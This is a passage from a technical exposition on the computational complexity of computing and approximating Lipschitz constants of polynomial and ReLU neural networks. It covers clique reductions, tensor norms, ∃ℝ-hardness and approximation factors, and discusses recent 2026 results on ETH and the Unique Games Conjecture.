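The general formula comes from a theorem that Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus published in 1965. Let z_i = x_i². For a unit input, the z_i are nonnegative and add up to 1, and the squared length of the output is the sum of z_i z_j over all edges. Motzkin and Straus proved that the largest value of this sum is ½(1 − 1/ω). Taking the square root and doubling gives L.

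*Lecture 4* (2016), lecture notes posted at the University of Edinburgh, gives a short proof. Suppose two vertices both carry weight but have no edge between them. The sum then contains no product of their two weights, so it changes at a constant rate as weight moves from one to the other. Moving all their weight to the vertex whose neighbors carry more total weight therefore does not lower the sum. Repeating this step eventually leaves all the weight on a clique. On a clique with k vertices, the sum is ½(1 − Σz_i²), as it was for the triangle. Spreading the weight evenly maximizes the sum at ½(1 − 1/k), which grows with k, so the sum is largest when the weight is on the largest clique.

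For example, suppose a graph has a triangle on vertices 1, 2 and 3, and a fourth vertex joined only to vertex 3. With a weight of ¼ on every vertex, the four edges give a sum of 4/16 = 0.25. Vertices 1 and 4 have no edge between them, and the neighbors of vertex 1 carry more weight than the neighbor of vertex 4, so moving the weight of vertex 4 to vertex 1 raises the sum to 0.3125. Evening out the weights on the triangle raises it to 1/3, the maximum.

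### What a fast algorithm for L would achieve

The constant L increases with ω, so L determines ω = 2/(2 − L²). A graph contains 50 vertices all joined to one another exactly when its clique network has L ≥ 1.4. If the largest clique has only 49 vertices, L is about 1.3997. A fast algorithm for comparing Lipschitz constants with a threshold would therefore solve the clique problem, which Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. Hillar and Lim add that quantum computers are unlikely to help, because complexity theorists do not expect them to solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time.

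In a graph with 1,000 vertices, L changes by at least 7 × 10⁻⁷ whenever ω changes by one, so seven correct decimal places of L would be enough to find ω. Since ordinary computer arithmetic carries about sixteen digits, the difficulty does not come from L being irrational.

Upper bounds are also harder to prove than lower bounds. A list of 50 vertices that form a clique proves that L ≥ 1.4, but to prove that L < 1.4, we must show that no such 50 vertices exist. *Self-concordance is NP-hard* (Lim, 2013) separates the same two questions for cubic forms, asking whether some input exceeds a bound and whether every input stays within it. The second question is co-NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in which "no" answers have quickly checkable proofs. If every true upper bound on L had a short proof, NP would equal co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. This difficulty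 directly affects robustness certificates because they need upper bounds.

### Which restrictions leave the problem hard

The clique network is already very simple, so the problem stays NP-hard under several restrictions. Each row of W and V contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so requiring sparse or nonnegative weights does not make the problem easy. Requiring each output's coefficient matrix to have low rank does not help either, because the matrix of x_i x_j has only two nonzero eigenvalues, ½ and −½. The problem also stays hard when the hidden layer has fewer units than inputs, because we can add enough unused inputs to meet this condition without changing L.

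Each output alone has Lipschitz constant 1, so the hardness comes entirely from combining the outputs into one Euclidean norm. The polynomial-time methods for a fixed number of outputs do not apply because a clique network has as many outputs as the graph has edges.

A second layer can combine the outputs of the clique network by squaring them and adding them up. This gives a single quartic output, the sum of x_i²x_j² over the edges, whose maximum on the unit sphere is ½(1 − 1/ω). Because its degree is 4, its Lipschitz constant on the unit ball is four times that maximum, 2(1 − 1/ω), or 4/3 for the triangle. Lasserre (2026), in *Benign cubic and quartic forms on the sphere*, uses the same quartic to show that minimizing quartics on the sphere is NP-hard. So with two bilinear layers, the exact constant can be hard to compute even when the network has only one output.

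### Nesterov's cubic

A single cubic output is enough. In 2003 Yurii Nesterov reduced the independent-set problem to maximizing a cubic form on the unit sphere. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them, so it becomes a clique if we swap edges and non-edges. Lim gives a version for cliques, which uses one variable u_i per vertex and one variable w_ij per edge:

g(u, w) = Σ u_i u_j w_ij, summed over the edges.

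For a fixed u, g is the inner product of w with the output of the clique network at u. Among all w of a given length, the one that points in the direction of that output maximizes g. If u and w are both unit vectors, the maximum of g is therefore the length of the longest output, √(½(1 − 1/ω)).

It remains to combine u and w into one unit vector. If the squared length of u is β, the squared length of w is 1 − β, and g shrinks by a factor of β√(1 − β). This factor is largest at β = 2/3, where it equals 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. Multiplying the resulting maximum by the degree, 3, gives the Lipschitz constant of the cubic on the unit ball:

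L = √(⅔(1 − 1/ω)).

This is the constant of the clique network divided by √3. For a single edge, the cubic is u₁u₂w₁₂. Its maximum is 1/(3√3), reached when all three variables equal 1/√3, and its Lipschitz constant is 0.577. For any graph, the cubic is a CCP network of degree 3 with one output, one hidden unit per edge, and weights that are again all 0 or 1.

Nesterov never published the manuscript. Its formula lacks a factor of 1/√2, and later authors copied the error. Lim demonstrates the error with a graph of three vertices and one edge, for which the two sides of the uncorrected equation are 1/√2 and 1. The corrected formula still determines the size of the largest independent set, so the hardness result stands. Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues (2016), in *Weak Decoupling, Polynomial Folds, and Approximate Optimization over the Sphere*, point out that the reduction rules out only approximation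 schemes that stay fast as the required accuracy increases.

### Hillar and Lim's theorem

Hillar and Lim proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether the spectral norm of a third-order tensor equals 1, or any other fixed nonzero rational number. Their proof also starts from cliques. In terms of layers, it duplicates every output of the clique network and adds l more outputs that each equal ‖x‖²/l, where l is a whole number.

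On unit inputs, the doubled edge outputs contribute at most 1 − 1/ω to the squared length of the output. The extra outputs contribute l times 1/l², which is 1/l. The squared spectral norm of the tensor is therefore

1 − 1/ω + 1/l,

and it equals 1 exactly when l = ω. For the triangle it is 7/6 with l = 2, 1 with l = 3, and 11/12 with l = 4. For a graph with n vertices, at most n such tests reveal ω. The repeated outputs may look wasteful, but they keep every entry of the tensor rational. Single copies would need factors like √2.

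In 2009, Brubaker and Vempala left open whether the norm is easier to compute for tensors that are symmetric in all three indices. Hillar and Lim showed that it is NP-hard for these tensors too, by turning Nesterov's cubic into its symmetric tensor.

These theorems concern tensors, but they carry over to networks because bilinear layers can produce all the tensors involved. A layer can represent any tensor that is symmetric in two of its indices, with slices B_k, by using one hidden unit for each product x_i x_j with i ≤ j. P then holds the coefficients, which are the diagonal entries of B_k and twice the entries above the diagonal. With n inputs this takes n(n+1)/2 hidden units, or 307,720 for a 28-by-28 image. That is large, but it grows only with the square of n, which is slow enough for a polynomial-time reduction.

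For a tensor with no symmetry, whose slices are matrices A_k, let the input be a pair of vectors (v, w) and let output k be vᵀA_k w. On the unit ball, ‖v‖‖w‖ is at most ½, so the largest output norm is half the tensor's spectral norm. L is twice that, so it equals the spectral norm. Computing spectral norms of third-order tensors and computing Lipschitz constants of bilinear layers are therefore equally hard, up to a polynomial change in size.

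### Beyond NP

NP-hardness is only a lower bound on difficulty. The exact threshold problem is probably harder than the problems in NP, and the class ∃ℝ (the existential theory of the reals) describes its difficulty. A problem belongs to ∃ℝ if it can be translated in polynomial time into the question of whether a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. *On the Complexity of Identification in Linear Structural Causal Models* (2024) lists computing Nash equilibria and training neural networks among the hardest problems in the class.

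Every problem in NP is also in ∃ℝ. The converse is unknown, because solutions over the real numbers can be too long to write down. For example, if a system starts with the number 2 and each of thirty equations squares the previous number, the last number has about a billion binary digits. James Renegar showed that a computer can solve every problem in ∃ℝ with a polynomial amount of memory, although the time may be exponential.

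The 2026 theorem by Majumdar that comparing a quartic form's spectral norm with a threshold is ∃ℝ-hard has a short core. Suppose we want to know whether the quadratic forms zᵀQ₁z, …, zᵀQ_r z all vanish at some nonzero z. Majumdar combines them into one quartic,

p(z) = B‖z‖⁴ − Σ(zᵀQ_i z)²,

where B is 1 plus the sum of the squares of all the entries of the Q_i. On the unit sphere, p is at most B, and it equals B only where all the quadratic forms vanish. The choice of B also keeps p at 1 or above on the sphere. The spectral norm, which is the largest |p|, is therefore the largest p, and it reaches B exactly when the forms have a common nonzero zero.

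For the single form z₁² − z₂², B = 3, and p reaches 3 at z₁ = z₂ = 1/√2, where the form vanishes. For z₁² + z₂², which vanishes only at the origin, B is also 3, but p equals 2 everywhere on the unit circle.

Majumdar starts from a single polynomial of degree at most 4 rather than from quadratic forms. The paper assumes, citing earlier work, that it is ∃ℝ-hard to decide whether such a polynomial has a zero with all coordinates between −1 and 1. The translation into quadratic forms contains a slip. It introduces new variables u through equations of the form u = v_a v_b, which mix terms of degree 1 and degree 2, but the next step requires every term to have degree 2.

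The theorem still holds because other work supplies the missing step. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of problems in ∃ℝ, lists finding a common nonzero zero of quadratic forms as ∃ℝ-complete, meaning that it is in ∃ℝ and as hard as any problem there. The catalogue credits a 2013 proof by Marcus Schaefer, with a small change that lowers the degree from 4 to 2. It also reports problems with Hillar and Lim's hardness proof for quadratic systems. Their spectral norm theorem has a separate proof, which relies on cliques.

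The hardness extends to single bilinear layers. Write ‖Q‖_F² for the sum of the squared entries of Q. By Lagrange's identity, ‖Q‖_F²‖z‖⁴ − (zᵀQz)² is the sum of the squares of

Q_ab z_c z_d − Q_cd z_a z_b

over all pairs of entries of Q. Each of these expressions is quadratic, so a bilinear layer can output all of them for every Q_i, plus ‖z‖² as one more output. The squared length of its output is then exactly p(z), and L ≥ 2√B exactly when the quadratic forms have a common nonzero zero. The layer for z₁² − z₂² simplifies to the outputs ‖z‖², ‖z‖² and 2z₁z₂, and it has L = 2√3.

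Majumdar does not claim ∃ℝ-completeness, but it follows quickly for bilinear layers without biases. The constant is at least c exactly when some unit vector x satisfies ‖f(x)‖² ≥ c²/4, and whether such an x exists is a question about polynomial equations and inequalities. The exact threshold problem is therefore as hard as any problem in ∃ℝ but no harder, and an algorithm can solve it, though possibly in exponential time.

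### Hard weights and trained weights

All these proofs build the weights from a chosen graph or system of equations, so the weights of a trained network need not be a hard case. *Some Applications and Limitations of Convex Optimization Hierarchies* (Ghosh, 2025) distinguishes this worst-case hardness from average-case hardness, which concerns randomly generated problems. Hardness for random weights and for trained weights would each need a separate argument.

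The exact constant is easy to compute for many clique networks. If we can draw a graph in the plane without crossing edges, it has no clique of more than four vertices, so we can find L by checking every set of four vertices. Similarly, Lim points out that engineers rarely need to test for self-concordance, a property of convex functions that guarantees fast optimization. The test is NP-hard, but they construct functions to have the property. We could likewise design a network so that its constant is known in advance, but ordinary training does not do this.

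Lasserre calls a form benign if every local minimum on the unit sphere is also a global minimum. For cubics, changing the sign of x turns minima into maxima, so on a benign cubic any method that climbs to a local maximum finds the true maximum. By one of his conditions, a cubic of the form (a·x)‖x‖² + E(x, x, x), where E is a symmetric tensor, is benign if the square root of the sum of the squared entries of E is less than ‖a‖/√90, or about 0.105‖a‖. For example, x₁(x₁² + x₂²) + 0.1x₂³ has a single local maximum on the unit circle, with value 1 at (1, 0), so its Lipschitz constant on the unit disc is 3.

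By contrast, x₁³ + 0.9x₂³ has a second local maximum at (0, 1), and a search that stops there would return a constant of 2.7 instead of 3. The same can happen with the clique network. If the graph consists of a triangle and a separate edge, a search that starts close to the edge's maximum ends with L = 1 instead of the triangle's 1.155.

Lasserre proves that a cubic of either kind stays that kind when all its coefficients change slightly, so neither kind is a rare coincidence. He leaves open which kind is more common as the number of variables grows. His examples also show that a form with several local maxima can still be easy to maximize, since the maximum of x₁³ + 0.9x₂³ can be read off directly.

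It would be useful to know how many input directions the outputs of a trained layer jointly depend on. Lasserre recalls his earlier result that if a polynomial depends on only m linear combinations of its inputs, optimizing it on the sphere reduces to a problem on a ball in m dimensions. The digit classifiers that Pearce, Dooms and Rigg cut down to ten eigenvectors per digit depend on at most 100 directions. That is far fewer than the 784 input dimensions, but a grid with only ten points along each of 100 directions would still have 10¹⁰⁰ points.

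## How closely can the constant be approximated in polynomial time?

For a bilinear layer with 784 inputs and 784 outputs, general-purpose polynomial-time algorithms are guaranteed to estimate the Euclidean Lipschitz constant only to within a factor of about 11. For three squaring layers, the guaranteed factor is over a million. Nobody knows whether these factors are close to the best possible, because the NP-hardness proofs for Euclidean distance rule out only very accurate estimates. For a single quadratic output in ℓ∞ distance, that question was answered in October 2026.

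An algorithm approximates L within a factor γ if it always returns a number between L and γL. Some of the algorithms below instead return a lower bound of at least L/γ, and multiplying it by γ gives an upper bound. Most of the published factors contain unspecified constants, which the figures for n = 784 omit.

### Why cliques rule out only very fine approximation

The clique network has L = √(2(1 − 1/ω)), which lies between 1 and √2 for every graph with at least one edge. We can therefore estimate L as √2 without looking at the graph and be at most about 41% too high.

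We can improve on this by searching the graph for a clique of six vertices, which takes on the order of n⁶ steps. If there is one, L is between 1.291 and 1.414, so √2 is at most 10% too high. If there is none, the search has found ω, and the formula gives L exactly. An error of at most 1% requires searching for cliques of 51 vertices. In general, a relative error of ε requires an exponent of about 1/(2ε). The running time is therefore polynomial for any fixed ε, but the exponent grows as ε shrinks. This is a polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS).

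The reduction from cliques rules out a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS), whose running time is polynomial in both n and 1/ε. On a graph with n vertices, raising the clique number ω by one changes the Lipschitz constant L by a relative amount of at least about 1/(2n²). Running an FPTAS with ε = 1/(4n²) would therefore determine ω in polynomial time.

Stronger theorems about cliques don't help, because large differences in ω produce only small differences in L. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that the size of the largest clique is hard to approximate even within a factor of nearly n. But a graph with ω = 10 has L = 1.342 and a graph with ω = 500 has L = 1.413, a difference of 5%. Proving that L is hard to approximate within a factor of 2 would require a different reduction, one that produces layers whose constants differ by a factor of 2.

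### Bilinear layers

Solving one eigenvalue problem for each of the m outputs gives a crude approximation of the tensor's spectral norm, within a factor of √m. Let M be the largest absolute eigenvalue of any of the coefficient matrices B_k. The spectral norm is at least M, because we can put all the weight on one output. It is at most √m·M, because the absolute values of the entries in a unit vector u of m output weights add up to at most √m. The factor √m is about 3.2 for ten classes and 28 for 784 outputs.

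Trying more directions u than the m coordinate directions lowers the factor. Suppose the multilinear form attains its spectral norm ‖T‖ at the unit vectors u*, x* and v*. With x* and v* fixed, the form is linear in u and equals ‖T‖(u·u*). So any u with u·u* ≥ τ gives a matrix Σ_k u_k B_k with norm at least τ‖T‖, and we can compute that norm without knowing x* or v*. A random unit vector in n dimensions typically has an inner product of about 1/√n with u*, but the best of polynomially many random vectors reaches the order of √(ln n/n). The factor is then √(n/ln n), or 10.8 for n = 784.

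Random directions give this guarantee only with high probability, which is a drawback for a certificate. *Approximating Tensor Norms via Sphere Covering* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2023) constructs explicit lists of directions that achieve the same factor with certainty. The lists don't depend on the weights, so one list works for every layer with the same number of outputs.

No polynomial-length list of directions can do better than this order of magnitude. Guaranteeing an approximation within a factor of 2 requires every point of the sphere to lie within 60 degrees of some direction on the list. In 784 dimensions, a spherical cap of that radius covers less than 10⁻⁵⁰ of the sphere, so the list would need more than 10⁵⁰ entries. This limit applies to methods that try fixed directions, and other algorithms may do better.

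### Higher degrees

The same idea extends to a homogeneous polynomial of degree d. Its tensor takes d vectors, and if we fix all but two of them, what remains is an ordinary matrix norm. Choosing each of the d − 2 fixed vectors at random costs a factor of √(n/ln n), for a total of

(n/ln n)^(d/2−1).

*Hardness and Approximation Results for L_p-Ball Constrained Homogeneous Polynomial Optimization Problems* (Hou and So, 2017) proves this bound for Euclidean balls, cubes, and the ℓ_p balls in between. It also proves that the exact problem is NP-hard on all of these sets for every degree d ≥ 3. On the Euclidean ball, using d separate vectors instead of a single repeated one does not change the maximum, by Banach's theorem.

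With 784 inputs and one output, the factor is 10.8 for a cubic and 118 for a quartic. A network with three squaring layers has degree 8, so its factor is 1.6 million.

Bhattiprolu and colleagues buy accuracy with running time, using sum-of-squares certificates. The clique network of a single edge shows what such a certificate looks like. The squared length of its output is x₁²x₂², and

¼(x₁² + x₂²)² − x₁²x₂² = ¼(x₁² − x₂²)².

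The right side is a square, so it is never negative. Therefore, on the unit circle, x₁²x₂² ≤ ¼, the output has length at most ½, and L ≤ 1, which is the exact value.

For a general f of degree d, let q be a multiple of 2d, and let c be the smallest number for which c‖x‖^q − f(x)^(q/d) is a sum of squares. Then |f| is at most c^(d/q) on the unit sphere. Finding c means solving a semidefinite program, an optimization over matrices without negative eigenvalues, which takes n^O(q) time. Bhattiprolu and colleagues prove that this bound exceeds the maximum of |f| on the sphere by a factor of at most about (n/q)^(d/2−1).

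For a quartic with n = 784 inputs, q = 8 gives a factor of 98, which is barely better than 118, and n⁸ is about 10²³. Getting the factor below 10 takes q = 80, and n⁸⁰ is about 10²³¹. For a bilinear layer, the squared length of the output is a quartic, so we can apply the method to it and then take a square root. With q = 8, this gives a factor of 9.9 for L.

Some polynomials have better guarantees. If all the coefficients are nonnegative, the factor is the square root of the general one, or 9.9 for a quartic at q = 8. For a polynomial with m monomials, it is √(m/q). Even these guarantees can be very pessimistic. For example, the squared output of a clique network has nonnegative coefficients, and we know its maximum to within a factor of 2 without any computation. For random quartics, however, a sum-of-squares bound at a fixed low level does overshoot, by a factor that grows at least as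 fast as √n, which is 28 here.

### Squaring layers and the 2→4 norm

The squaring layer (Ax)⊙(Ax) has Lipschitz constant L = 2‖A‖²_{2→4} on the unit ball, so approximating the norm within a factor of γ approximates L within a factor of γ². The layer's special form allows much better guarantees than a general bilinear layer does.

Let A have m rows, let σ be its largest singular value and let r be the length of its longest row. For a unit input x, no entry of Ax exceeds r and the length of Ax is at most σ. The sum of the fourth powers of the entries is therefore at most r²σ², which gives

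L ≤ 2σr.

The 2→4 norm is at least r, since a unit input along the longest row produces an entry of that size. It is also at least σ/m^(1/4), because the 4-norm of a vector with m entries is never smaller than its length divided by m^(1/4). Multiplying these bounds gives L ≥ 2σr/m^(1/4). So 2σr is at most m^(1/4) times L, or 5.3 times L for 784 hidden units. Computing it requires one singular value computation. For the three rows at 120 degrees, σ = √1.5 and r = 1, so 2σr is 2.45. The true constant is 2.12, and using the spectral norm alone gives 3.

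In *Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2 → q Norm*, Hopkins and Tiegel (2026) credit this argument to Steinberg. They report that Guth, Maldague and Urschel improved the factor for the norm to m^(1/12) in 2025. This gives a factor of m^(1/6) for L, which is 3.0 for 784 hidden units.

Those factors grow with the width of the layer. Hopkins and Tiegel's own algorithm approximates the norm within n^(1/8), where n is the number of inputs, however many rows A has. For 784 pixels, that is a factor of 2.3 for the norm and 5.3 for L. The previous best width-independent factor for L was n^(1/3), or 9.2. If we ignore constants, the new guarantee for L improves on the 2025 result of m^(1/6) only when m exceeds n^(3/2), which is about 22,000 hidden units for 784 pixels.

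The new algorithm computes eigenvalues of a family of matrices and takes on the order of m²n² + mn³ steps. It returns an input whose output is within the guaranteed factor of the largest possible output. Hopkins and Tiegel separately prove that a sum-of-squares certificate of the same quality exists, though finding it requires solving a large semidefinite program. An earlier algorithm also achieved the factor n^(1/8), but its running time was exponential in roughly √n.

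The theorem also covers higher powers. A layer that cubes every entry of Ax has L = 3‖A‖³_{2→6}, and the approximation factor for L is √n, which is 28 when n = 784.

| Network, Euclidean distance | Method | Factor for L | At n = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear layer, n outputs | One eigenvalue problem per output | √n | 28 |
| Bilinear layer, n outputs | Covering the sphere of output weightings | √(n/ln n) | 10.8 |
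| Bilinear layer, n outputs | Sum of squares, q = 8 | √(n/8) | 9.9 |
| Squaring layer, n hidden units | 2σr | n^(1/4) | 5.3 |
| Squaring layer, n hidden units | Guth, Maldague and Urschel's bound | n^(1/6) | 3.0 |
| Squaring layer, any width | Eigenvalues of a family of matrices | n^(1/4) | 5.3 |
| One quartic output | Random vectors | n/ln n | 118 |
| One output of degree 8 | Random vectors | (n/ln n)³ | 1.6 million |

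### Additive error

A different kind of guarantee allows an error of ε‖T‖_F, where the Frobenius norm ‖T‖_F is the square root of the sum of the tensor's squared entries. *Learning the closest product state* (Bakshi, Bostanci and colleagues, 2024) uses this version of the problem to find the unentangled quantum state closest to a given one. Its algorithm takes n^poly(1/ε) time, which is polynomial when ε is fixed. The tensor problem is NP-hard for order 4 if ε must shrink as an inverse power of n.

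For a bilinear layer, we can flatten the tensor T into a matrix with one row per output. The squares of its singular values add up to ‖T‖_F², so fewer than 1/ε² of them exceed ε‖T‖_F. If we ignore the output directions for the other singular values, we lose at most ε‖T‖_F. We can then search over a grid of weightings of the remaining combined outputs. With ε = ½, at most three combined outputs remain, a case that Hu, Jiang and Li solved to high accuracy in seconds for 50 inputs.

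‖T‖_F can be much larger than the spectral norm we want. For the clique network on 784 vertices, ‖T‖_F is 392 and the spectral norm is 0.71. An estimate with error ε‖T‖_F is therefore uninformative unless ε is below 0.0018, and even if the exponent were only 1/ε, n^(1/ε) would then be about 10¹⁶⁰⁰. Low rank narrows the gap somewhat. For a classifier with ten outputs and coefficient matrices of rank at most ten, ‖T‖_F is at most ten times the spectral norm.

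For squaring layers, Hopkins and Tiegel cite an algorithm that approximates the fourth power of the 2→4 norm in n^O(1/ε²) time, with an additive error of at most εσ²r². This error bound is more useful because σ²r² is the simple upper bound given above, so the relative error is small whenever that upper bound is nearly tight.

### Hardness of the 2→4 norm after the fall of ETH

The NP-hardness of the 2→4 norm does not exclude a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates it within a fixed constant, such as 2. In 2012 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that approximating the norm within a factor of 1 + 1/n^c is NP-hard for some constant c, but this result also excludes only very accurate estimates.

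A standard way to amplify such a gap is to take the Kronecker product of A with itself. The product A⊗A replaces each entry of A with that entry times A, and its 2→4 norm is the square of A's. Taking the product of k copies of A turns a gap of γ into γ^k, while the size grows from n to n^k. A fixed gap like 1.01 could therefore be amplified to any constant while the matrix stays polynomial in size. But a gap of 1 + 1/n^c needs about n^c copies to reach even a factor of 2, and the matrix would then be exponentially large.

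Barak and colleagues also proved a much stronger result under an extra assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). If ETH holds, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the 2→4 norm within any constant factor, or even within a factor that grows more slowly than 2^√(log n). *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) defines ETH as the assumption that, for some constant c > 0, no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) time, up to a polynomial in the length of the formula. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each.

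ETH is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later with a separate algorithm. Both companies formalized their results in the proof checker Lean. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had posted an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof by late November.

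The new algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, gives the exponent in OpenAI's Lean version as n(log log n)²/√(log n), up to a constant. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is just exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The algorithms don't change how Lipschitz constants are computed in practice, but every lower bound that assumed ETH can no longer rely on it.

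For the 2→4 norm, a weaker assumption can replace ETH. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point to Weak ETH, the assumption that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) time for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict it. Brunner and colleagues also prove that Weak ETH is equivalent to a hypothesis from 1990, and that it still supports lower bounds by the usual kind of reduction, where a formula is measured by its total size s.

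The reduction of Barak and colleagues turns a formula of size s into a matrix of size about 2^√s, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. A polynomial-time algorithm that approximated the norm within a constant would therefore solve 3-SAT in roughly 2^O(√s) time, which would contradict Weak ETH. The hardness extends to larger factors. Hopkins and Tiegel quote the precise theorem that approximating the norm within exp((log n)^a) takes at least exp((log n)^(1+δ)) time whenever 2a + δ < 1. Working backwards through the Kronecker powers, a faster algorithm would solve 3-SAT in time 2^(s^c) with c = (1+δ)/(2−2a), which is below 1 exactly when 2a + δ < 1. For a = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, c is 0.92. So under Weak ETH, polynomial-time algorithms cannot reach a factor of exp((log n)^a) for any a below ½. Only the endpoint, a factor of about 2^√(log n), needed the full strength of ETH.

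These statements describe growth and give little information about a particular size. At n = 784, 2^√(log n) is 8.6, while Hopkins and Tiegel's formula gives a factor of 2.3. For a square matrix, n^(1/8) is larger than 2^√(log n) only when n exceeds 2⁶⁴.

One lower bound requires no assumptions but applies only to sum-of-squares methods. Hopkins and Tiegel report that certifying the 2→4 norm within a constant factor takes a number of levels that grows almost as fast as log n. A polynomial-time version uses a fixed number of levels, so it cannot achieve a constant factor on every matrix.

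The known hardness results depend on the input norm. For the squaring layer, L = 2‖A‖²_{p→4} for any p-norm on the inputs, because the Jacobian sends v to 2(Ax)⊙(Av) and, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, v = x is the worst case. Ghosh proves that the p→q norm is hard to approximate within almost polynomial factors when p < q and 2 is not between them, which includes the 3→4 norm. His proof assumes only that some problem in NP has no randomized algorithm running in 2^((log n)^O(1)) time, and the refutation of ETH doesn't affect this assumption. His theorem narrowly excludes Euclidean input distance (p = 2), the case most people care about.

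### What the Unique Games theorem settles

For one quadratic output xᵀBx on the cube, with distance measured in ℓ∞, the Lipschitz constant is L = 2‖B‖_{∞→1}. This norm is the largest value of Σ B_ij s_i t_j when every s_i and t_j is 1 or −1. If we replace the signs by unit vectors and their products by inner products, the problem becomes a semidefinite program, which we can solve efficiently. Grothendieck proved in 1953 that the replacement raises the maximum by at most a constant factor, now called Grothendieck's constant, which lies between 1.67 and 1.79.

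For the matrix B = [3, 1; 1, −2], maximizing over unit vectors gives 5.40, while maximizing over signs gives 5. The semidefinite bound on L is therefore 10.8, compared with a true value of 10 and an eigenvalue bound of 12.8. The semidefinite bound is at most 1.79 times the true value for any number of pixels, whereas the eigenvalue bound's ratio to the true value has no fixed limit.

No polynomial-time algorithm can achieve an approximation factor better than Grothendieck's constant unless P = NP. Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer proved this in 2009, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture. A unique game is a list of conditions on pairs of variables, in which the value of either variable determines the value of the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which we can satisfy nearly all the conditions from games in which we can satisfy almost none. OpenAI published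 a proof of the conjecture in October 2026, which the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) describes as a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, as a result, doing even slightly better than semidefinite programming is NP-hard for a whole range of optimization problems.

The earlier NP-hardness threshold for the ∞→1 norm was π/2, or about 1.57, given by a general formula in Ghosh's thesis. The hardness carries over to bilinear layers, even though their coefficient matrices are symmetric, because any matrix M can be embedded in a symmetric one. The symmetric matrix with off-diagonal blocks M and Mᵀ and zero diagonal blocks has exactly twice the ∞→1 norm of M.

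The constant is much harder to approximate for cubic outputs in this distance. Bhattiprolu and colleagues cite a proof that the maximum of a cubic over the cube is hard to approximate within a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)) for any ε > 0, assuming that NP problems have no algorithms running in 2^((log n)^O(1)) time. Under this assumption, going from degree 2 to degree 3 raises the best possible approximation factor from a constant to almost polynomial in n.

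The Unique Games theorem does not settle the 2→4 norm, which is tied to a different problem called small-set expansion. That problem is to distinguish graphs that contain a small set of vertices with few edges leaving it from graphs in which every small set has many edges leaving it. If a set contains a fraction δ of the vertices, the vector equal to δ^(−1/2) on the set and zero elsewhere has squared entries that average 1 and fourth powers that average 1/δ. When few edges leave the set, this vector lies mostly in the space spanned by the graph's top eigenvectors, so the 2→4 norm on that space is large if δ is small. An algorithm that approximates the norm within a factor of γ can therefore detect such sets with δ up to about 1/γ⁴.

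In 2010, Raghavendra and Steurer proposed the small-set expansion hypothesis, that detecting small isolated sets is hard. The hypothesis implies the Unique Games Conjecture, but no one has shown the converse, so a proof of the conjecture would leave the hypothesis open. The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists no result under the hypothesis's name. A proof that detecting small isolated sets is NP-hard would show that approximating the 2→4 norm within a constant factor is NP-hard too. If the hypothesis is false, the norm could still be hard to approximate for other reasons.

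### ReLU networks are harder to approximate

For ReLU networks with three layers of weights, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a multiplicative approximation of the Lipschitz constant unless P = NP, because a ReLU network can be exactly constant except in a region that is hard to find.

To see this, take a 3-SAT formula with m clauses and give each variable a real input x_i, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For each clause, compute max(0, 1 − the sum of its literals), where a negated variable counts as 1 − x_i. This is zero if the clause is satisfied. Let h(x_i) be the distance from x_i to the nearer of 0 and 1, which is a sum of four ReLU units. Now set

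g(x) = ½ − m·Σ h(x_i) − the sum of the clause terms,

and let the network output max(0, g(x)). A satisfying assignment gives g = ½. If there is none, rounding every x_i to 0 or 1 leaves at least one clause violated, and the penalty m·Σ h(x_i) outweighs anything the clause terms can gain by moving away from the rounded point. Then g is at most −½ everywhere and the output is always zero. The Lipschitz constant is zero exactly when the formula has no solution, so an algorithm that approximated it within any factor, even a million, would solve 3-SAT.

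In 2025 Vincent Froese, Moritz Grillo and colleagues proved a finer hardness result for approximation, which gives strong evidence that even when the number of inputs is small, no algorithm can confine the exponential part of its running time to that number. They also concluded from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) that exhaustively enumerating the network's linear regions is essentially optimal, though that conclusion no longer has this assumption behind it.

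A polynomial network cannot vary only within a small region, because a polynomial that is constant on any small ball is constant everywhere. Evaluating the network at a few random points therefore determines, with probability 1, whether L is zero. If f is homogeneous of degree d and M is its largest output length on the unit sphere, moving the input by ε/d changes the output by at most εM. A grid with that spacing therefore gives L within a factor of 1/(1−ε), and for a fixed degree and accuracy, its size is exponential only in the number of inputs. Adding depth weakens the guarantees, however, since each squaring layer doubles the degree and more than squares the factor (n/ln n)^(d/2−1).

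## How loose is the product of layer norms?

Engineers usually bound a network's Lipschitz constant from above by multiplying the norms of its weight matrices. Scaman and Virmaux trace this bound to a 2014 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it arguably the most popular one for large networks. The bound is always valid and takes seconds to compute, but it can be very loose. For the clique network of a complete graph with 101 vertices, the true Euclidean constant on the unit ball is 1.41, while the simplest product bound is 200. The product bound for the same network is exact in ℓ∞ distance.

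### The bound for one bilinear layer

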